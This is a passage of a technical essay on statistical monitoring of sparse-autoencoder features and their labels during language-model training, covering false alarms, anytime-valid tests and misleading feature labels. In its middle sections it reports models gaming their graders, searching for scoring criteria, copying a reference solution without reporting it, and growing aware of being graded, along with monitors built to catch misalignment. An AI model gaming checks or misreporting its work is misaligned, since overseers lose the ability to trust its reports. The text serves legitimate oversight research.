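S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift that one wants to catch. Subtracting it pulls the sum back toward zero while the feature is normal, and the maximum keeps a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later rise. A second CUSUM with the signs reversed watches for falls.

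Here is an invented series with k = 0.5 and h = 4, in which the feature rises from step 5 on:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The alarm goes off at step 9, although no single value is beyond the usual cutoff of 1.96.

Statisticians judge such a detector by its average run length, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm if nothing changes, and its detection delay, which is the number of steps between a real change and the alarm. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. An alternative is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the delay.

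An average run length of 10,000 steps is excellent for one feature, but with 262,000 unchanged features it still means about 26 false alarms per step. The table shows the drawbacks of stricter thresholds. Its figures use a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed values and assume the scan detects only rises.

| Threshold h | Average run length per feature | False alarms per step, 262,000 features | Delay for a rise of 1 standard deviation |
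|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 780 | 8 steps |
| 5 | 940 | 280 | 10 steps |
| 7.4 | 10,000 | 26 | 15 steps |
| 17.5 | 262 million | 0.001 | 35 steps |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length between false alarms, so making false alarms 26,000 times rarer, from the third row to the last, little more than doubles it. That delay is acceptable in a run of thousands of steps, but in the 25-step Diplomacy run the alarm would usually come after training ended. Larger changes are quicker to detect, and a rise of three standard deviations would take about seven steps at the strictest threshold.

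This table is based on independent values with a known normal level, but values in training rarely meet either condition. If neighboring values have a correlation of 0.5, the average run length in the third row falls from 10,000 steps to roughly 100, because a chance rise tends to last for several steps and the CUSUM adds it up. The scan would then raise about 2,600 false alarms per step.

An error in the normal level has a similar effect. If we estimate the level from the first five checkpoints, the standard error is 0.45 standard deviations. A feature whose level we underestimate by that much will also have an average run length of about 100 steps. We would underestimate the level by at least this much for about 16 percent of features, or 42,000. A longer reference period would help, but a model in training may never be stable long enough to provide one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe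 anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method for this situation, the backward confidence sequence, which looks for a change from any level to any other.

### Tests that allow constant looking

An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how often we check. A test that stays valid under constant checking is called anytime-valid.

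For example, we could give the current checkpoint and a saved early one the same prompt, and record which output scores higher on the apology feature. If the two models apologize equally, each is equally likely to win. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.4 when the current checkpoint wins and by 0.6 when it loses, which averages to 1 under the null hypothesis. After eight wins in ten comparisons, the e-value is 1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3. If the current checkpoint really wins 70 percent of the time, the logarithm of the e-value grows by

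0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

per comparison on average, and it takes about 36 comparisons to reach 20.

This test asks whether the checkpoints have differed since the beginning. If the change comes late, the gambler may already have lost most of the money. An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop a general method for building them. In one version, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, the detector adds up all the bets started so far. With e_t for the factor from step t alone, the total is

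M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1).

If nothing changes, each step adds at most 1 to the expected total. An alarm that sounds when M reaches 10,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 10,000 steps. A CUSUM-style version keeps only the best bet, replacing M_{t−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{t−1} and 1. Unlike the figures in the CUSUM table, this guarantee doesn't require a normal distribution or a long series. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* presents e-detectors as the first methods with a proven run length for many problems of this kind.

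Autocorrelation can still break the guarantee. Shin and colleagues' example doesn't assume independent, identically distributed data, but each bet has to be fair given everything that happened before. Suppose we bet on a feature's raw score, neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the last score was two standard deviations above the mean. The next score should average one standard deviation above the mean, so a bet on a high score is no longer fair.

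Comparing the model with a saved checkpoint avoids this problem if both generate new outputs each time. As long as the two behave the same, the next comparison is equally likely to favor either one, whatever the earlier results were. Random drift could still cause an alarm, and another training run might not repeat that drift.

New outputs also speed up detection. With 36 comparisons per checkpoint, if a feature suddenly starts winning 70 percent of them, its total would reach 10,000 after about four checkpoints. The total would reach 262 million after about seven, which is high enough to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 steps across 262,000 features. The same outputs can be used to test every feature, so most of the added work is generating 72 outputs per checkpoint. Changes in features that are inactive in most outputs take longer to detect, because ties provide no evidence.

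Developers could also start with a detector that takes little compute, then test its alarms on new outputs. If the detector raises 26 false alarms per step and the second test requires an e-value of 1,000, at most 0.026 false alarms per step would remain on average, or about one every 38 steps. The second test would need about 84 comparisons to confirm a feature that wins 70 percent of them.

### Keeping the false share low as results arrive

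The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. Online FDR procedures instead decide on each test as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. In a simple one, called LOND, the t-th test has the p-value threshold

α × γ_t × (discoveries so far + 1),

where α is the acceptable FDR and the γ's are fixed in advance and add up to 1. One choice is γ_t = 6/(π²t²). With α at 0.05, the threshold at the 1,000th test is then 3 × 10⁻⁸ if there have been no discoveries and 3 × 10⁻⁷ if there have been nine. Past discoveries buy more lenient thresholds because a longer list can contain more false discoveries without a higher false share.

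This makes it risky to count the same feature again at every checkpoint. If one feature is high by chance at step 10 and stays high until step 20, it can produce eleven false discoveries, each of which loosens the threshold for later tests. Counting a real change in formatting at every checkpoint could also allow more false discoveries among other features. It is better to count a feature once and test it again only for a further change from its new level.

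| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee requires | Effect of autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | how often false alarms occur | known normal level, correct model of the noise | alarms come far too often |
| Anytime-valid test | probability of ever raising a false alarm | each bet is fair given the past | guarantee fails unless the bets allow for it |
| E-detector | how often false alarms occur | each bet is fair given the past | guarantee fails unless the bets allow for it |
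| LOND with p-values | FDR of all discoveries so far | valid p-values, independent or positively dependent | p-values are too small, and one error counts repeatedly |
| LOND with e-values | FDR of all discoveries so far | valid e-values, with any dependence between them | harmless between tests, but can make each e-value invalid |

### Watching fewer quantities

A monitor that tests fewer quantities needs less correction for multiple testing. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect that the data reaching a machine learning system no longer resemble the data it was built on. They first reduced each input to fewer numbers and then ran two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Testing each variable separately with a Bonferroni correction worked about as well as testing all variables together. The method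 of reducing the inputs mattered more, and using a pretrained classifier gave the best results.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that a classifier trained to tell old data from new helped them judge whether a shift was harmful. This judgment is especially important during training because every update changes the model a little, so a sufficiently sensitive test will always find a difference.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers chose only seven traits to track: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they ran the original model with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it, and took the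 difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt as the trait's direction.

Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how far the model's average activations on a fixed set of neutral prompts had moved along each of seven directions. A random forest, a type of statistical model, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They calibrated it for each of four language models on four training datasets, then tested it on 36 runs with three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6 percent of its gradable answers to 72 questions misaligned.

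The monitor classified 98.1 percent of 468 checkpoints correctly. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). The researchers estimated an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 4.4 percent for the false-alarm rate, treating the 36 runs rather than the 468 checkpoints as independent units. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the 12 runs that stayed safe all used the same dataset, which barely moved the models. In a separate, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained the models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless training moved two of the models 65 and 72 percent as much as the dangerous training did. The monitor still raised false alarms on only 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of dangerous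 ones.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on the random forest. Two other statistical models, given the same seven movements, had false-alarm rates of 11.6 and 21.1 percent on the main test. This difference was hard to predict from the calibration data, because all three models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on dangerous and on safe checkpoints) of about 71 percent when the researchers held out one calibration dataset at a time. I therefore expect a new monitor of this kind to have a false-alarm rate above 2 percent at first.

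The labels are noisy too. A checkpoint is labeled dangerous if at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. A model with a true misalignment rate of 4 percent would reach five about one time in six, so some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may be errors in the labels.

The monitor gives less advance warning than the classifier in the Diplomacy project seemed to give. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioral test crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The monitor takes little compute, and it is mainly useful for deciding when to run the full behavioral test.

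A baseline that used SAE features missed 31.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 19.9 percent of safe ones. The gap is smaller when both methods use the same statistical model, ridge regression. The seven traits then had a similar false alarm rate, 21.1 percent, but missed only 16.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. The SAE was also a weak baseline, with just 256 features to describe 3,584 to 4,096 numbers. The researchers applied it to the average activation over all prompts, which can hide a feature that is active on only a few of them. The result is evidence for choosing relevant directions in advance, but it is weak evidence about scans with large SAEs.

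### When the training changes

A monitor calibrated on one kind of training may fail on another. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data, the monitor still missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints in runs that trained on harmful advice. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68 percent, probably because three of the four models then had few or no dangerous examples in the calibration data. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when it was applied to a larger Qwen model without recalibration. It also never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when training began.

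Long runs cause the opposite error, false alarms. The researchers trained the four models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, and none became dangerous. An alarm based only on how far the model had moved along the main direction of change still flagged about 69 percent of these harmless checkpoints, because it didn't distinguish harmful change from harmless change.

They fixed it by calibrating a new alarm on a long harmless run and adding the training step and the average speed of movement as inputs. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs, with a false alarm rate of zero for three of the models and 2.8 percent for the fourth. It went off when the estimated probability of danger passed 50 percent, but it worked only in a narrow range around that threshold. At 40 percent, it would have flagged a quarter of the harmless checkpoints from Qwen, and at 60 percent,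 it would have missed a quarter of the dangerous ones from LLaMA.

These monitors also detect only the kind of danger they were calibrated on, so they can't replace a scan for unexpected changes.

### Flagging the top one percent

Large developers also monitor single transcripts to find episodes worth reading. Anthropic did this with SAE features while training Claude Mythos Preview. It picked features related to concerns such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and others that had stood out in earlier investigations. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's maximum activation. It flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

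By construction, this rule flags about 1 percent of transcripts per feature, even if the model never misbehaves, as long as the new transcripts resemble the calibration set. With 50 independent features, 39 percent of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. If one transcript in 10,000 contains real deception and a feature catches all of it, only about one in 100 of that feature's flags is correct.

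Such a flag is therefore a reason to read a transcript, not evidence that the model has changed. Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters and remove those where a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying clusters and found real problems. In one case, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts were harmless.

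The flags could also reveal a trend if the calibration set stays the same. If developers recalculated the percentile for each new batch, the share of transcripts flagged would always be 1 percent. With a fixed set, one feature should flag about 100 of 10,000 independent transcripts, with a standard deviation of 10, so 130 flags would be a clear rise. But longer transcripts could also cause such a rise, since doubling the length would raise the share flagged from 1 percent to about 2. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread have tried averaging the model's activations over each turn of a conversation before applying the SAE, which leaves fewer activations to read and should also reduce the effect of length.

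Anthropic expanded the monitoring for its next major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Anthropic ran probes for chosen concerns on every transcript during most of post-training, then clustered and reviewed the highest-scoring transcripts. A probe meant to detect boredom turned up a case in which the model copied a reference solution from a project's history and didn't say so in its report.

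The company also tracked how often a related version of the model seemed aware that its work would be graded, using snapshots from training. A tool translated the model's activations into short descriptions, which another model then judged. Awareness rose during training, mostly in coding tasks where Anthropic had already judged that the model could exploit its grader. It changed less in the lower-risk comparison tasks, which makes a general drift in the tool a less likely explanation. A separate monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also showed a rise. Anthropic could not measure the same thing with SAE features. It suspects that its SAEs lacked the right features or that its method of interpreting them was inadequate, so an SAE scan might have missed this trend.

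Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different order of work. Behavioral monitoring first selected the worrying transcripts, and an automated investigator then examined the model's activations in those. This avoids an alarm for every unusual activation, but it misses any change inside the model that hasn't yet affected its behavior.

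## Does the label given to a flagged feature describe what changed?

A scan finds a trend in a feature's numbers, but people act on the feature's label. The label can be wrong even when the trend passes every statistical test, because those tests use only the numbers.

### How a label is written

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual labeling procedure. A language model writes a description of the feature, typically 10 to 20 tokens long, then uses it to predict where the feature is active in other text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

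The label depends on what the labeler is shown and asked to produce. Jiang and colleagues mark the tokens that activate the feature and ask for one unified property, if possible, instead of a list. This makes labels easier to use, but a feature that activates on two unrelated things will get a label that either describes only one of them or vaguely covers both.

The label also depends on which texts the strongly activating ones are compared with. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a labeler that compares them with texts that don't activate the feature at all. HypotheSAEs, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compares them with weakly activating texts. It looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.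 It writes three labels for each selected feature and keeps the one that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

By default, the strong examples come from the top tenth of a feature's activations. In a small collection of Wikipedia articles, this can produce a label like "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues used a wider range of activations for that collection and admit that deciding when a label is too specific is a judgment call.

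### How a real trend gets the wrong name

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead readers about what it represents, even when they share an obvious theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons, here single entries in BERT's final layer, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

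They explain this "interpretability illusion" by the narrowness of each dataset and by BERT's habit of representing similar sentences similarly. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, 82 percent of the time compared with 80 percent. (Researchers later used the same term for a different problem, in experiments that alter a model's activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that perfectly good explanations can count as illusions in that sense.)

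SAE features usually have clearer meanings than BERT's neurons, but their labels can also fail on new text. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, then finding the features that increased most for each tone. The SAE's developers had written the features' labels from other conversations. For the casual tone, the top feature had a fitting label about slang and informal speech. For the imaginative tone, the top feature's label was about groups gathering to share stories, which a judge model rated as unrelated. That feature had responded to the change in tone, but its label would have misled a reader about what changed. Most labels did better. The top five features per tone scored 0.80 on average, where 1 means the label matches the true change and 0.5 means it is related.

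A labeler who knows the trend may also choose the interpretation that makes the best story. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the model that labels single features isn't told how they changed. But the model that combines the labels into hypotheses is given the size and direction of every difference and asked for the "most significant, interesting differences". The instructions do tell it to ignore features whose labels don't fit the marked tokens, which should remove some of the worst errors.

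Dropping the features with dull labels makes the remaining labels less reliable. Suppose a scan flags 200 features, of which 180 track things like punctuation and 20 track notable behavior. The labeler gives striking labels to 9 of the dull features (5 percent) and dull labels to 4 of the notable ones, so 13 of the 200 labels are wrong. After the features with dull labels are dropped, 25 remain, and 9 of their labels (36 percent) are wrong.

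### A real trend with a label that didn't change

Take the earlier case of an "apologizing" feature that is also active on the word "unfortunately". Here are invented counts for it, from 10,000 early and 10,000 late passages:

| Type of passage | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| apology (feature strongly active) | 300 | 300 |
| "unfortunately" without an apology (feature weakly active) | 100 | 400 |
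| all passages that activate the feature | 400 | 700 |

The feature's trend is real. The feature is active in 4 percent of early passages and 7 percent of late ones, a difference of more than nine standard errors if the passages are independent. Apologies stay at 3 percent of passages. They activate the feature most strongly, so the top ten examples are all apologies, and almost anyone would label the feature "apologizing".

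Two numbers describe how well the label fits. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, here 600 of 600, or 100 percent. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label, here 600 of 1,100, or 55 percent. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71.

Recall falls from 75 percent in the early passages to 43 percent in the late ones, which shows that something other than apologies grew. Scoring a label separately on early and late text is therefore useful.

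A score based only on extreme examples would not reveal the problem. To choose between labels, HypotheSAEs treats the top tenth of activations as positives and the bottom tenth as negatives. Here the top tenth would contain only apologies and the bottom tenth only passages with "unfortunately", so "apologizing" would get a perfect F1 score. The error could still show up later, when the method tests whether the label itself predicts the outcome in new text.

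Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a feature's trend can differ from its label's trend. Let S be the share of late passages among those that activate the feature, minus the share among those that don't. For the feature, S is 700/1,100 − 9,300/18,900 = 0.14. For the label, we compare passages with and without apologies, and S is 300/600 − 9,700/19,400 = 0. If both trends point the same way or one is zero, the theorem states that they differ by at most

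(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of passages without the label and without the feature).

In this case the limit is (1 − 0.55) / 0.945 ≈ 0.48, so the label's trend can disappear. Precision and recall would both have to exceed about 86 percent to guarantee that the label has some of the trend.

Something similar happened with real data when Movva and colleagues wrote ten labels for each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings. For one feature, a label about billing and refund disputes explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while a label about the restaurant's attempts to deal with complaints explained 0.3 percent and was not significant. Both labels described the same feature, so the difference came only from their wording.

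### Circular analysis

People often support a label with a few fitting examples and a chart of the trend. These provide no new evidence if they come from the same data used to select the feature. Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42 percent) contained at least one circular analysis, and the descriptions in another 20 were too incomplete to tell. The researchers don't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular part.

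They also showed how large the distortion can be. They took brain scans from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. They used all of the data to select the voxels that differed between conditions, then split the data in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified which judgment people were making with over 90 percent accuracy, and it did just as well when random numbers replaced the brain scans. When they selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy for the judgment fell to chance on real scans, but the classifier could still identify the kind of object about 75 percent of the time.

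Separating the training and test data didn't help in this experiment, because the selection had already used both. For the same reason, developers have to keep confirmation data out of the scan itself. Hiding some of the scanned passages from the labeler isn't enough.

Circular analysis can also distort the description of a real change. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B. The test found significantly more activity in A in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. Similarly, features selected for their rise from the first checkpoint to the last will tend to jump at the last checkpoint, even if they leveled off earlier. A label like "sudden late rise in apologies" might describe mostly noise. *Ten common statistical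 mistakes to watch out for* gives the related example of researchers who group neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones become more active.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined inflated effect sizes in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They collected 274 correlations between brain activity and personal traits from 55 articles. They estimated reliability at no more than about 0.8 for the trait measures and about 0.7 for the fMRI measures. Even if the activity and the trait matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be only √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, but many articles reported higher ones. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had done their analyses and got answers about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then used the same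 data to report the correlation for those voxels.

To show how this can produce an apparent effect where none exists, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With ten people in each experiment, a voxel must have a correlation above 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes appears strongly correlated with the trait.

Several researchers objected to the article. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that testing the whole brain is a valid single step for finding where a correlation exists, and that the charts made afterwards are only descriptive. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues replied that inflated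 correlations were common, but that a second, much more serious error was known to affect only two papers.

Both sides' arguments apply to scans of training. A proper correction can establish that a feature changed, but the correlation reported with its label will usually be too high. For example, a feature with a true correlation of 0.6 can pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.84 for a Diplomacy-sized scan only if chance makes its measured correlation much higher.

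### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person was using a particular mental process. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack warned that this conclusion is weak if many other processes activate the same region. In a database of imaging studies, activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, was about 2.3 times as likely in language studies as in other studies. Seeing activity there would raise a 50 percent probability that a task involves language to only about 70 percent.

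People can make the same mistake with a feature when they know that apologies activate it, see it become more active, and conclude that the model apologizes more. In the worked example, every apology activates the feature, but by late training fewer than half of the passages that activate it contain an apology. Testing the feature on more apologies would not reveal this. Someone has to check what else activates it, including text that activates it only weakly.

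### Predicting where the feature is active

A fair test of a label uses text that the labeler hasn't seen and that includes all levels of activation in realistic proportions. It counts both false positives, where the label predicts activity that isn't there, and misses, where the feature is active on something the label doesn't cover.

Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes its score too high when the feature is rare. Suppose the label fits 80 of 100 active passages and only 1 of 100 inactive ones. Its F1 score on these 200 passages is 0.88. But if the feature is active in 1 percent of ordinary text, 10,000 passages contain 100 active ones and 9,900 inactive ones. At the same rates, the label fits 80 active passages and 99 inactive ones, so more than half of the passages it fits are inactive and its F1 score drops to 0.57.

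Movva and colleagues found their own test useful despite its limits. For each of the 20 restaurant features, they compared the labels with the highest and lowest F1 scores. The higher-scoring label predicted ratings more accurately for 17 of the 20 features. Together, the 20 higher-scoring labels explained 76 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 61 percent for the lower-scoring ones.

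Average label scores are more reliable than single labels. Chanin measured the average label score for one SAE five times with different random seeds, and got 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But among the ten labels that Movva and colleagues wrote for each feature, the median F1 score was 0.79 for the best and 0.53 for the worst. So a scan with a good average score can still have a bad label on the feature that matters. Chanin also found that the average score couldn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin couldn't check the score against known correct answers, because the artificial data with known features contained no natural language.

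A set of labels can also identify a text without describing it well. A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compared ordinary SAE features with features computed from activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. Using the ordinary features, a judge model picked the right turn from ten candidates 95 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the averaged features. But it chose the averaged features over the ordinary ones as a complete description 77 percent of the time. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was related to wrong answers.

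### Writing the label without knowing the trend

In blind labeling, the labeler isn't told which training step each example comes from, the direction of the trend or the purpose of the scan. It gets equal numbers of early and late examples in random order, drawn from all activation levels. In the worked example, a sample of 20 chosen this way would contain about 12 apologies and 8 uses of "unfortunately" without an apology, so the labeler would have a good chance of detecting both.

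The labeler should also be able to answer that there is no pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of random sentences mixed with sets of top-activating ones, without telling them which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and exactly one did in another 38 percent, so on average a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of them. A language model that has to label every feature would presumably describe a pattern in every random set.

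*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, and it allows features to go without a label. It first keeps only features with a clear difference between the two models. A labeling model then checks whether each feature's examples belong together, and a second round of labeling can keep, replace or reject the label. The researchers corrected or discarded the remaining bad labels by hand. This process removes incoherent labels, but the researchers mostly judged the results by reading them, so a coherent label could still describe a part of the feature that has nothing to do with the difference between the models.

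### Testing the labeled behavior for a trend

The most direct test is to measure the behavior the label describes, without using the feature. A judge reads fresh rollouts without knowing which training step they come from and marks whether each one shows that behavior. Researchers then test those marks for a trend. In the worked example, apologies would stay at 3 percent, and 10,000 passages from each period would be enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point. With 500 passages from each period, the margin would be about 2 points, so finding no trend would be much weaker evidence against the label.

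The judge can repeat the labeler's mistake. If the judge counted a fifth of the passages with "unfortunately" as apologies, the apparent rate of apologies would rise from 3.2 to 3.8 percent, with a p-value of about 0.02. Someone should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, especially on passages that activate the feature but don't fit the label.

HypotheSAEs includes a similar test, but uses the outcome instead of the training step. Movva and colleagues generated 20 labels for each of three tasks: predicting clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. A language model marked whether each label applied to texts not used in the earlier steps. Of the 60 labels, 45 were significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 20 labels in each task, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The other 15 labels weren't necessarily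 wrong, because the test included all 20 labels for a task at once, so a label that repeated another could fail. Replacing the selected features with their labels lowered the explained variation in restaurant ratings by 6 percentage points and caused no loss in the Congress data, so labels can preserve nearly all of what a feature predicts.

A label can also be correct but add nothing to what people already know. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that analyses presenting existing knowledge as a discovery may have affected over 3,000 studies of brain networks. A scan would do the same if it reported "detailed explanations" in a run where developers already knew that answers had become longer. Movva and colleagues checked for this in the Congress data by adding 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. With those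 phrases included, 28 of the 33 significant labels still helped to predict a speaker's party.

Jiang and colleagues tested labels for changes between language models. They compared how five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answered 1,000 prompts, and had a judge model check the labels of features that became more common. For example, later models discussed trade-offs more often. This supports the labels, but the judge read the same answers that the labels were based on.

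Another trend, suggested by a pair of features, was that models increasingly treat objects as people during role-play. The researchers tested this by generating 185 new role-play prompts, and the judge found that the behavior did increase across models, with GPT-5 doing it almost every time. This is good evidence for that label, though the researchers chose to present only one such pair.

Their standard for accepting other labels was low. When comparing two sets of answers, they counted a label as valid if the judge found a difference of more than 1 percentage point. If two models each show a behavior 10 percent of the time, and 1,000 answers are sampled from each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so chance alone would often produce a "valid" label. This matters little for their largest result, that Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with an eager phrase like "Of course!" 51 points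 more often than any other model they compared. It matters more for LLaVA's disclaimers about individual differences, which were only 1.4 points more common than those of the model it was based on.

A label-swap control would show how easily a label can pass such a test. Researchers would take labels from features that didn't change, match them to the flagged labels by how common the behavior is, and run the same test on them. Suppose 24 of 30 flagged labels show a trend in fresh rollouts, but so do 9 of 30 swapped ones. Then some of the 24 trends probably come from something that affects many behaviors at once, such as longer answers or a lenient judge. Neither the labeling methods above nor the judge test in the Diplomacy project included this control.

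## Does the flagged feature affect what the model does?

A feature can show a real trend and have an accurate label without helping to produce the behavior. Suppose a feature activates whenever the model has just written an apology. Its activity would perfectly track how often the model apologizes throughout training, but removing it would not stop the model from apologizing, because the feature only responds to apologies already written.

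Developers can use a feature as an alarm if it rises when apologizing rises, whether or not it causes the apologies. But suppressing the feature will reduce apologies only if the model uses it to produce them. Changing the features in the Diplomacy scan couldn't change what the Qwen model wrote, because they belonged to Gemma 3, which read the games afterwards.

### What correlations leave open

Suppose two features, A and B, always have the same value in ordinary text, and a model's output depends only on B. Feature A correlates perfectly with the output, but raising A alone does not change the output. A second model whose output depends only on A would produce exactly the same data, so no correlation or significance test on those data can distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires changing one feature without changing the other.

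Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Ordinary text moves a model's activations only in certain directions, and an intervention may move them in a direction that ordinary text never does. Without further assumptions about the model, the data then can't determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect. In their experiments, each group of test prompts with the same task, answer and length had at most 11 members. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the group varied. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this finding is partly due to the small samples.

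The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. If the output falls by 0.02 for each unit of a feature's activation, and that activation is 3, then setting it to zero should raise the output by about 0.06. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, is enough to make this prediction for every feature.

Guo and colleagues tested such predictions on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They set individual features to zero and measured how the log-probability of the answer changed. When zeroing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which extrapolates from how the feature and the output vary together across prompts, was right in only 17 to 35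 percent.

The probe did worse than chance because it read only the last token of the prompt. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no effect for them, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall, which is the more general problem. When steering used features selected by a statistical importance test, the effect calculated from the gradient was typically 3 to 5 percent of what the original probe implied.

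Correlational rankings also put features in the wrong order. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Of the 39 features the importance test selected, ablating the top-ranked one barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards for its contrast, but a broader comparison supports the same conclusion. The gradient gave the top rank to the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for the importance test and one for the probe.

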